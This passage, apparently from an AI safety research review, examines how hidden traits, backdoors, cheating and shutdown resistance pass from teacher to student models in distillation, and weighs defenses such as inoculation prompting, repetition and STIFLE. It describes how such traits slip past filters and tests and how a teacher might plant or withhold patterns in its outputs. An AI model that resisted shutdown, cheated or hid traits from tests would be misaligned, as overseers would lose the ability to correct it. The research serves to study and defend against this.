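| Replacing 5% to 20% of the data with the student's own answers | Lower | Lower |
| Inoculation prompt that names the preference | Much lower | About the same |

The student model did all the paraphrasing. When it rewrote whole answers, it often shortened long solutions and dropped some of the reasoning, so the next student kept only about a third of the accuracy gain. Rewriting in chunks of roughly 1,400 characters kept nearly nine-tenths of it. Paraphrasing only the prompts did not reduce mathematics accuracy, but it left most of the preference in place. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found paraphrasing unreliable in their tests on mathematics solutions, where many students still acquired the preference. Freezing some of the student's layers reduced transfer only partly, and mathematics accuracy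 fell further with each frozen layer.

Mixing in the student's own answers diluted the skill along with the trait. Repeating a smaller set of examples did much better at reducing the trait while keeping the skill. Every run had the same number of training steps, but the number of different examples ranged from 1,000 to 16,000. With 8 or 16 passes through the data, the preference rose early in training and then declined. Accuracy did not fall steadily with more repetition, and the best final accuracy came from four passes over 4,000 examples. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student that sees the same answers repeatedly memorizes their wording and learns less of the faint pattern they share.

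### More data makes the trait clearer

The repetition result agrees with a larger study of data size. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers with a hidden preference. In one experiment, every student took 18,750 steps and saw about 300,000 lists, counting repeats, so only the number of different lists varied. The table's last column gives the student's final margin, in log-probability, for the teacher's trait over the alternatives.

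| Different lists | Passes through the data | Improvement on the number task | Margin for the teacher's trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 1.09 | 6.7 |
| 60,000 | 5 | 1.17 | 7.4 |

Students learned the visible task about equally well, but the hidden preference more than tripled. Larger datasets also made the preference more specific. With 1,000 lists, the teacher's preferred animal gained the most for only 2 of 16 animals, and a student whose teacher preferred tigers might prefer lions. With 40,000 lists, the teacher's animal gained the most for 14 of 16.

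A worse trait showed the same trend. When the teacher's system prompt told it to be evil, LLM judges rated 10.7% of its student's answers unsafe after 10,000 number lists and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Human judges, who did not know which model wrote each answer, gave similar figures. A developer who tests distillation on a small pilot dataset could therefore see a harmless student and then get a harmful one from the full run.

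Repetition works as a remedy only if the student can learn the skill from a small set of examples. Llama 3.3 70B already solved 40% of the problems, and 1,000 examples were enough to improve it. A student with fresh weights also has to learn language, so 1,000 examples would not be enough.

Repeating passages may also fail with on-policy distillation. It barely reduced transfer in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the student models wrote a new continuation each time a passage was repeated, so they did not learn from the same text each time.

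### Inoculation and the problem of naming a trait

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to every training example and leaves the request out after training. The student should then associate the trait with the request and not adopt the trait as its normal behavior. Tan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can reduce subliminal learning.

This might work because distillation is driven by the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose a teacher that loves owls chooses a certain word 10% of the time, while the student would choose it 4% of the time. Training raises the student's score for that word in proportion to the difference, 0.06. If the prompt "You love owls" already raises the student's probability to 9%, the difference is only 0.01, so the increase is one-sixth as large. The student therefore learns less, and its probability stays near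 4% when the prompt is removed.

Prasanna and colleagues tried six training prompts. One was an ordinary assistant prompt and another was meaningless Latin filler. The other four told the student that it loved animals in general, told it that it loved a fictional animal such as Hedwig (an owl), repeated the specific animal's name three times, or told it that it loved that animal. The student's mathematics improved about equally with all six. Its preference for the animal weakened as the prompt came closer to stating that preference, and vague prompts did not suppress it.

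This is a serious limit for a trait that nobody has specified. A developer who could describe the trait well enough to inoculate against it could usually test for it directly. The developer who most needs protection suspects that something is wrong with the teacher but does not know what. A prompt such as "You resist your overseers" might cover refusing a stop order but miss complying slowly, or complying only while someone is watching.

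The prompt must also be able to elicit the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt elicits the trait more strongly. In its own tests, prompts requesting misaligned behavior often failed to elicit it, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. A trusted student that reliably defers to its overseers might likewise ignore a request to resist them, and then the prompt would do little to shrink the gap.

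Even a well-chosen inoculation prompt may leave a model with the trait, which then appears only when something triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when the inoculation prompt was added back. Some harmless prompts of a similar form had the same effect, as did prompts with the opposite meaning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, after one form of inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the trait's label. Inoculating with an invented token instead of the label cut this to at most 8%.

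Prompts seem to bring back more of the behavior when they resemble the training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought back more of it produced activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that even cues such as "quarantine mode", which resembled the training prompt but didn't contain its special token, raised misalignment.

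These four studies trained on openly bad examples, so they do not show that a subliminal preference would also stay hidden until a trigger appeared. But Prasanna and colleagues tested every student under an ordinary assistant prompt, which would not reveal a preference hidden in this way. In this report's terms, inoculation may suppress the preference rather than remove it.

Diluting bad data has a similar weakness. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions such as "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

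### Methods that need no name

Inoculation and several methods that target a trait directly require knowing the trait. For example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% by limiting the student's drift toward the trait during training. Repetition and paraphrasing do not require knowing the trait, so the claim in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) that all existing defenses do is too strong.

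Egan and colleagues' alternative, STIFLE, looks for whatever a teacher passes on regardless of the task. The teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. Each copy's weights change by some amount $\Delta_j$. Skills differ between datasets, but a trait that colors everything the teacher writes should add nearly the same change every time. The method estimates the trait's direction as

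$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose three datasets move the weights along a trait direction by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, and along an unrelated skill direction by 2, 6 and 4. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 2.67. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

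Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they plot, subtracting some amount of it removed the preference without harming the task. Subtracting much more pushed the model far the other way, and it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer could use that effect to identify the trait.

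The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which seems safe for a love of owls but less so for resistance to stopping. An agent trained to finish long jobs may learn persistence and reluctance to stop together, in which case datasets with more of one would also have more of the other. Egan and colleagues have not yet tried traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as reluctance to obey a stop order.

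Liminal training, which temporarily penalizes the student for departing from its original predictions, does not require naming the trait either. Yanagisawa and colleagues varied the strength of a constant penalty. As they weakened it, mathematics improved first and leveled off, while the animal preference kept rising, so a moderate penalty kept most of the skill and blocked much of the trait. Applying a penalty in the first pass through the data worked better than applying it in the last. The loss of skill varied by model, and Llama 3 8B ended 7.3 percentage points worse at mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that a similar penalty can increase transfer, which is another reason for caution.

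### Whether skills need demonstrations

Prasanna and colleagues think their better remedies worked because training data can demonstrate a skill openly, whereas a trait filtered out of the data can pass only subliminally. Methods that disrupt subliminal transfer should therefore do little harm to skills. Their results support this for mathematics, but they do not show that skills can pass only through demonstrations.

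Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with letter counting in *Beyond Owls*. The model has to count how many times a certain letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B, on 39,600 examples and had it answer ordinary Alpaca requests. After removing anything related to counting or spelling, they trained another copy of the original model on 11,000 of the remaining answers by hard-label distillation.

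| Model | Letter-counting accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original Qwen | 27.3% |
| Control student | 26.6% |
| Student | 44.1% |
| Its teacher | 97.6% |
| Student, with LoRA on attention weights only | 59.8% |
| Its teacher, with LoRA on attention weights only | 95.2% |

The control student learned from the original model's answers to the same requests, so the improvement came from something in the trained teacher's answers. Instructions alone could not reproduce this improvement, because the best system prompt reached only 29.8%. A steering vector optimized directly for the task reached 48.8% but failed completely on counts from 11 to 15, which were outside the training range. The student that scored 59.8% got 11.1% of those right. The steering-vector account of subliminal learning therefore seems incomplete for skills.

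The gain did not transfer to a different base model. The researchers trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on the Qwen teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, which showed that it could learn the task.

The failure may reflect Nemotron's low initial ability as well as the different starting weights. The test contained equal numbers of problems with each answer from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer would score about 9.1%. Nemotron therefore started with almost no ability to strengthen, while Qwen already had some.

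Another experiment suggests that training on unrelated text can strengthen a weak ability much more easily than it can create a new one. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task no model could have seen before. Its student learned from word lists and everyday answers with all digits and related words removed. With soft labels, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. With hard labels they explained none, although the student learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did. For two other random networks, even the soft-label students did slightly worse than the linear formula.

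Dong and colleagues found something similar for mathematics. They fine-tuned a teacher on school-level word problems and had it write number lists. Students trained on those lists improved on both school-level and competition problems, while students whose teachers had trained on scrambled solutions improved much less. Dong and colleagues caution that the students may have learned habits of answering more than mathematical reasoning.

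This complicates the proposal to expose a suspect teacher by distilling it on everyday chat. Prasanna and colleagues hoped that chat would transfer a teacher's misalignment but little of its skill at evading tests. If the student can already recognize some tests, chat might sharpen that ability too. The students in these experiments stayed well below their teachers, so the proposal could still work. None of them started from fresh weights, where Lee and colleagues found that most of a suppressed ability did not transfer.

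*Beyond Owls* also tested behavior closer to hidden resistance by steering a teacher to cheat at computer chess, where it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

In a third test, the teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for no other prompts. The untriggered backdoor in Prasanna and colleagues' test did not transfer, so a conditional behavior can transfer in some set-ups but not others.

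The result depended heavily on the set-up. The French students learned from soft labels, and the researchers kept only the half of the lists most typical of the teacher. When they let LoRA change all the layers at the same rank, the rate never rose above 1.0%. A hard-label student acquired the behavior, reaching 17.0% before falling to 8.5%, but it needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Draganov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that deliberately planted traits can also survive filtering.

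## What the cases imply for a model trained to defer

Nobody appears to have distilled a model that resists shutdown or correction into fresh weights. Any conclusion about deference is therefore an inference from other traits and from two studies that come fairly close to this case.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unwanted behavior. Resisting shutdown is one of their eight target behaviors. Two of their four search methods use a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to have the behavior. In one, the teacher answers everyday prompts, and a keyword filter and a judge model remove every answer that hints at the behavior. The other keeps the answers in an existing dataset that the teacher is most likely to give with the system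 prompt relative to without it. Each dataset has about 150 examples, and during the search they tested the datasets on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The search produced 6,575 datasets across the eight behaviors. Machine learning researchers who read samples of the data correctly predicted the resulting behavior in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A frontier model was correct 86% of the time on the same datasets. A developer who reads distillation text for signs of resistance would probably miss some. The two teacher-based methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviors, which is mildly reassuring if resistance is open-ended. But these teachers showed the behavior openly and the student was already pretrained, so the study is weak evidence about a suppressed disposition or a fresh student.

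*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) concerns agents that act by issuing commands. The teacher had a habit of choosing an unsafe action, and the student acquired it despite training only on recordings of safe work from which the researchers had removed telltale keywords. In one version, the habit was to try chmod first, a command that changes who may use a file, whenever a task involved permissions. An agent's reluctance to stop might pass through its work records in a similar way, even if none of them contains a stop order.

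### The cases side by side

| Case | Student's weights | Training data | What crossed | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, unlearned teacher | Fresh | Teacher's probabilities on the whole pretraining text | Wanted abilities | Most of the suppressed ability |
| Lee and colleagues, oracle teacher | Copy of a model that had the ability | Oracle's probabilities on the same text | The oracle's outputs | The oracle's slow relearning |
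| Cloud and colleagues | Same base model | Filtered number lists | Animal preferences | The same preferences, when the base models differed |
| Brockers and colleagues | New hidden layers, shared output heads | Meaningless outputs on random noise | Digit recognition | Usable digit recognition, when the class head was new |
| Tang and colleagues, hard labels | Pretrained from different starting weights | Filtered number lists | Animal preferences, in some runs and mostly weakly | Any detectable preference, in the other runs |
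| Tang and colleagues, soft labels | Separately pretrained | Teacher's probabilities on ordinary text | A preference for bears, in most pairs | Almost all of a preference, in the one pair tested without animal names in the loss |
| Askin and colleagues | Same base model | Teacher's scores for the student's own answers | Much of the teacher's misalignment | The rest of it |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Same base model | Answers to everyday requests | Quirks and, apparently, some of the habit of denying them | A backdoor that never triggered |
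| Dubiński and colleagues | Same base model | Number lists or everyday answers | Part of a backdoor, a tendency to cheat, some letter counting | Letter counting, when the base models differed |
| *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | Same model or a smaller one in its family | Number lists or everyday answers | Benchmark knowledge, and a backdoor through probabilities | The backdoor, through text |

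Only Lee and colleagues distilled a teacher with a suppressed trait into a student with fresh weights, and the trait they suppressed was an ability. In every case where a trait passed through unrelated data, the student had either been pretrained or shared its output heads with the teacher. Nobody has looked for subliminal transfer in a language model that began distillation with fresh weights.

### Why the findings are compatible

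Distillation can pass on a trait only if the trait changes the teacher's outputs on the distillation text. Let $z_{\text{with}}(x)$ be the outputs of a teacher with the trait on a prompt $x$, and $z_{\text{without}}(x)$ those of an otherwise identical teacher without it. The trait's trace on that prompt is

$$t(x) = z_{\text{with}}(x) - z_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Lee and colleagues' unlearned teachers had a trace close to zero, whereas subliminal learning starts from a teacher whose trait is active. For example, a teacher that prefers cats might give the digit 7 a probability of 0.32 at some point in a number list, where the same model without the preference gives it 0.30. The trace is then 0.02, although a reader would see nothing about cats in the list.

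A nonzero trace passes on the trait only if the student responds to it in the right way. A student from the same base model can reproduce the 0.32 most easily by moving toward loving cats. A fresh student can learn the 0.32 as a fact about digits, since nothing in its random weights connects the digit 7 with cats. So the suppression of the teacher's outputs and the different starting point both protect a fresh student. Lee and colleagues tested these two protections only together.

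*Selective Transfer* gives a similar explanation for its own results. A broad property, such as knowledge of a benchmark, changes the teacher's predictions at many positions, while a backdoor should leave them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. The results with number lists support this. A teacher trained on school science questions passed some of that knowledge to a smaller model in the same family, which scored 8.9 points higher than a similar student whose teacher had not trained on them. That teacher and its student differ in size, so they could not have shared starting weights. The refusal backdoor hardly passed through text at all.

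The backdoor results also show how a conditional behavior can affect a teacher's outputs even when its condition isn't met. Students the same size as their teachers learned from the teachers' probabilities on everyday requests, without seeing any backdoor examples, and then refused 69% and 85.5% of triggered requests. The trigger in these runs was three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", which the researchers picked because they were frequent in the distillation text. Each word alone probably made the teacher slightly more likely to refuse. Such a small change would rarely show in the teacher's text, but it is in the probabilities every time one of the words appears.

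Resistance to shutdown could easily depend on such a combination. A model might resist only when an operator orders a permanent shutdown, a long task is nearly complete and no one is reviewing its actions. The distillation text may never contain that combination, but it will contain operators, nearly finished tasks and unreviewed actions separately. Removing every stop order from the text would not ensure a trace of zero.

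### What each finding means for deference

The favorable prediction is that a fresh student will lack any resistance that does not affect the teacher's outputs on the distillation text. This follows from the argument above and has some support from Lee and colleagues' students. The prediction is weaker for a disposition than for an ability, because resistance requires few skills of its own. An agent that can plan a long job and work around obstacles already has most of what it needs to work around a stop order. A fresh student distilled to be a good agent will learn those skills openly, and a little further training might then be enough for it to use them against an operator.

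Distilling into a student of the same lineage cannot show whether distillation removes the resistance. If the resistance arose in pretraining, a student that starts from the pretrained checkpoint already has it, just as Lee and colleagues' copy of the original model kept its Korean. If it arose later, such as in reinforcement learning, the checkpoint lacks it, but the student can readily acquire it from traces in the teacher's outputs, as Dubiński and colleagues' students acquired part of a backdoor and a tendency to cheat. Such a student might still end up without the resistance, but only through luck or good filtering.

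The unlearning step also needs a forget set, which is hard to build when resistance is hidden. Developers can collect cases where the model ignored a stop order, but these won't include resistance that no longer shows in its behavior. If Lee and colleagues' method amounts to filtering, as Fabien Roger argued, a filter built from ordinary stop orders may miss resistance to retraining or to orders relayed by another agent.

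Training a model to defer can serve as the suppression step, which makes distilling the result a version of Unlearn-and-Distill. The suppression is narrower, though, because deference training covers the situations its designers thought of, while the unlearning methods reduced performance across a whole subject. The student will copy the teacher's behavior in any other situation the distillation text includes. In situations the text doesn't include, the student has to extrapolate, and whether it will stop or carry on is an empirical question.

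Deference may pass from teacher to student by the same route as resistance. The shared-start argument applies to good and bad traits alike, and Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could sharply reduce misalignment in its students even when the training text was harmful. Deference is also easier for a developer to pass on than hidden resistance, which has to pass through faint traces, because deference can appear openly in the data. The teacher can stop, accept corrections and explain its objections in thousands of recorded sessions, and even a fresh student can learn from these.

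However, deference learned from open demonstrations might be shallow. A student that has learned to write "Stopping" after an order has learned the most visible part of deference, but it may not have learned to leave its overseers able to correct it when no one has given an order.

A co-author on Lee and colleagues' paper made a similar distinction when a reader asked online whether distilling an aligned model gives an aligned student. The co-author thought their results weakly suggested that aligned behavior, such as not saying harmful things and being hard to trick, would transfer and might even become more robust. Pretrained models may contain many personas, one of which later training selects, and distillation might pass on mainly that one. The co-author was much less sure about deeper properties, such as whether a model is scheming, and worried that misalignment could emerge in any training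 after distillation. The persona idea is appealing for deference but untested.

### Whether a fresh student becomes receptive

The protection that a different starting point gives the student may weaken over a distillation run that lasts as long as pretraining, if the student's output head comes to match its teacher's. This is an inference, and no experiment has tested it.

However, Lee and colleagues' students also trained for a full pretraining run, and most relearned the suppressed ability slowly. This result is inconclusive because the teachers' outputs contained so little of the ability that even a receptive student would have had little to learn from them. In Tang and colleagues' tests, other models that had finished pretraining from different starting weights were also only weakly receptive to number lists.

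If the inference is right, text late in the run would matter more than text at the start, because by then the student would be better able to decode it. A developer could save the most carefully screened text for the end. This takes little extra work, but it helps only if the screening removes traces as well as visible misbehavior.

The danger may also depend on the kind of resistance. Prasanna and colleagues expect a model that coherently pursues a hidden goal to keep track of it, since it has to watch for opportunities. A backdoored model need not represent its hidden behavior until the trigger appears. On this view, a model waiting for a chance to escape correction would leave more traces than one with a dormant habit, so the more dangerous kind of resistance would also be more likely to reach a student. The one direct check does not support this idea. When Prasanna and colleagues told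 their quirky teachers to think about their goals while writing the distillation answers, transfer tended to fall under the most demanding test prompt and rise under the plainest one, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Greenblatt's proposal

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposes using distillation to remove misalignment from a powerful model. The developer trains a student to imitate the powerful model's work, choosing one it is confident is not seriously misaligned, either because the student is weak or because its weights are random. "Weak" refers to the student's initial ability. The student may have as many parameters as the powerful model, and the aim is to recover nearly all of that model's capabilities.

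Distillation offers hope because the developer has much more choice over the training data the second time. The developer has to train the first model on whatever makes it most capable, including tasks that reward bad habits. Greenblatt's example is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The developer can then briefly train that model not to cheat on a chosen set of tasks, use it to generate work on only those tasks, and filter out the remaining cheating. The student model learns the skills from data that no longer rewards cheating.

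The proposal carries over fairly directly to deference. Reinforcement learning on long jobs rewards finishing, so it may teach an agent to resist orders to stop. The developer could train the agent to stop promptly on a selected set of jobs, record it doing those jobs, and distill the recordings into a model from before the reinforcement learning. This works only if the earlier model lacked the resistance, which Greenblatt considers a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025.

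Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student might learn to predict how a scheming agent would act without becoming one. It would then behave like a mixture of many possible agents that all agree on the distillation data but differ elsewhere, and some of them would make mistakes that a developer could notice. Developers could also find it easier to correct the student afterwards by training it to imitate people or a weaker model that is not scheming. But the student might copy its teacher so exactly that it also reproduces the teacher's behavior in rare situations.

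The post describes several ways the plan could fail. Some bad behavior might be too subtle to filter out. Even with no bad behavior to learn from, the student might end up with the teacher's internal structure. Or training any sufficiently capable agent to perform well on the task might tend to produce a schemer. Greenblatt regards this last case as possibly hopeless, and rates techniques based on distillation as mildly to moderately promising overall.

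Greenblatt suggests questioning a student throughout training, because a student that becomes misaligned from subtly bad examples may go through a period when it understands what is wrong with them but is not yet inclined to lie about it. Questioning could catch the student in that period. Prasanna and colleagues' students now provide some evidence for this, since their confessions rose and then fell, although their teachers had an implanted habit of denial and the students shared the teachers' pretraining.

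An older forum post, *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation*, proposed a cruder version of the idea. It argued that repeatedly distilling a model into new copies of itself produces ever simpler functions, so complicated power-seeking that does not help with the training data should disappear. One reply objected that power-seeking helps with a wide range of tasks, and the discussion reported no experiment. Simpler functions might even be less deferent, since an agent that always finishes its task follows a simpler rule than one that stops for authorized overseers and ignores forged orders.

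### The double bind

Prasanna and colleagues describe using distillation both to expose a suspect model through a weaker student and to give a trusted student the suspect model's skills. Together, these uses form an argument that Redwood Research calls the distillation double bind. The developer gains something whether or not the misalignment passes to the student, unless the student acquires both the misalignment and enough skill to conceal it.

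The argument assumes that models below some level of ability cannot fool the tests. Prasanna and colleagues state that they tested the two halves of the double bind only in separate settings, not together. In their results, quirks passed best to a student with the teacher's own pretrained base, but the remedies that kept skills and blocked an animal preference used a student from a different family, to which most of the quirks might not have passed anyway.

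A capable teacher might also interfere with distillation. Prasanna and colleagues note that a model able to control the faint patterns in its own outputs could hold back incriminating ones, or plant harmful ones in data meant to teach only skills. This would be harder to catch if people could not read the model's reasoning.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer has to know whether the teacher's resistance transferred to the student. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has hidden resistance, with a 40% chance that it transfers and tests reveal it, a 15% chance that it transfers and stays hidden, and a 45% chance that it does not transfer. The student then tests clean in 60% of cases, and in a quarter of those (15 out of 60) it is resistant. Either outcome would be useful if the developer could identify it, but a clean result does not distinguish a safe student from one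 whose resistance the tests missed.

Producing a student without resistance and finding out whether its teacher had any are separate goals that call for different students. Fresh weights suit the first goal because they are least likely to pick up a hidden trait. For the same reason, finding no resistance in a student with fresh weights is poor evidence that the teacher was deferent. A student from the teacher's lineage is more likely to pick up its resistance, so it is a better test of the teacher but a worse replacement.

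### A test that would separate the cases

An experiment could test removal directly by crossing two kinds of teacher with two kinds of student. It would need a model small enough to pretrain several times but able to follow a stop order in a simple task. The steps would be:

1. Pretrain a model and save a copy.
2. Train one version to carry on after stop orders. Give a second version the same amount of training on the same tasks, with examples in which it stops.
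3. Give both versions the same deference training until both stop every time in standard tests. These are the resistant teacher and the clean teacher.
4. Distill each teacher into a student with fresh weights and into a student that starts from the saved copy. The clean teacher's students are the control students.
5. Fine-tune every model briefly on examples of resisting, and measure how often each then ignores stop orders of a kind that was not in those examples.

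The same-lineage students have to start from the copy saved before the resistance training. If they started from the teacher's final weights, they could inherit resistance from those weights, and the experiment would not show whether it had passed through the outputs. An oracle model, trained from scratch and then trained to defer without any examples of resisting, is the standard for judging whether resistance has been removed. Distilling with and without stop orders in the text would show whether resistance passes openly or through unrelated material. Relearning tests on copies saved partway through distillation would show whether a fresh student becomes receptive to resistance.

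The relearning step has a known weakness because fine-tuning on a few kinds of resistance teaches any model a general habit of resisting. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) suggest a way around this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to argue against its own shutdown only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. A control version never did so. Ten attacks meant to bring out hidden behavior, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, drew it from both models at indistinguishable rates.

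They then fine-tuned both models on 450 examples of open opposition to shutdown, without the system prompt, but let training change only a random fraction of the weights. With 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behavior learned to show it everywhere faster than the control. For most behaviors, the gap was widest at 3% to 10%. The control caught up when training could change all the weights, and neither model learned anything when it could change very few. Changing a small fraction of the weights is presumably enough to strengthen an existing behavior but not to build a new one.

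The method also worked on seven of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to hide quirks, even though its examples only resembled each quirk. An experimenter might therefore not need to know the exact form of the resistance. However, Kane and colleagues picked those seven models because their quirks showed clearly. They have not compared the method with other auditing methods under realistic conditions or applied it to distilled students. Each student in a comparison should have a control with the same kind of starting weights, because fresh and long-trained networks may respond differently to the same restricted fine-tuning.

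The figures below are invented to show how the results would look. Each is the percentage of 200 new stop orders that the model ignores after the relearning step.

| Model | Resistant teacher | Clean teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher itself | 60 | 22 |
| Its fresh student | 25 | 23 |
| Its same-lineage student | 45 | 24 |
| Oracle model | 20 | 20 |

The robustness score that Lee and colleagues used for partly refreshed weights applies here, with the resistant teacher in place of the model that only went through unlearning. For the fresh student, it is

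$$\frac{25 - 60}{20 - 60} = 0.875$$

Distillation into fresh weights closed 87.5% of the gap between the teacher and the oracle, while the same-lineage student closed 37.5%, or (45 − 60)/(20 − 60).

Comparing each student with its control shows how much of the remaining resistance came from the teacher. The fresh student ignores orders 2 percentage points more often than its control. With 200 orders each, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so there is no sign that resistance passed to the fresh student. A small effect is still possible, but it would take about 3,600 orders per model to make a 2-point difference twice its standard error. The same-lineage student ignores orders 21 points more often than its control, which is more than four standard errors. Since it started from weights without the resistance, that difference must have come through the teacher's outputs.

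A fresh student can also score high despite transfer from its teacher. Suppose the clean teacher's fresh student had ignored only 15% of orders, perhaps because it learned deference from its teacher more thoroughly than the oracle did from its own training. The resistant teacher's fresh student would still score 0.875, but its rate of ignoring orders would be 10 percentage points higher than its control's, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Something would have passed to it from the resistant teacher that the comparison with the oracle did not show.
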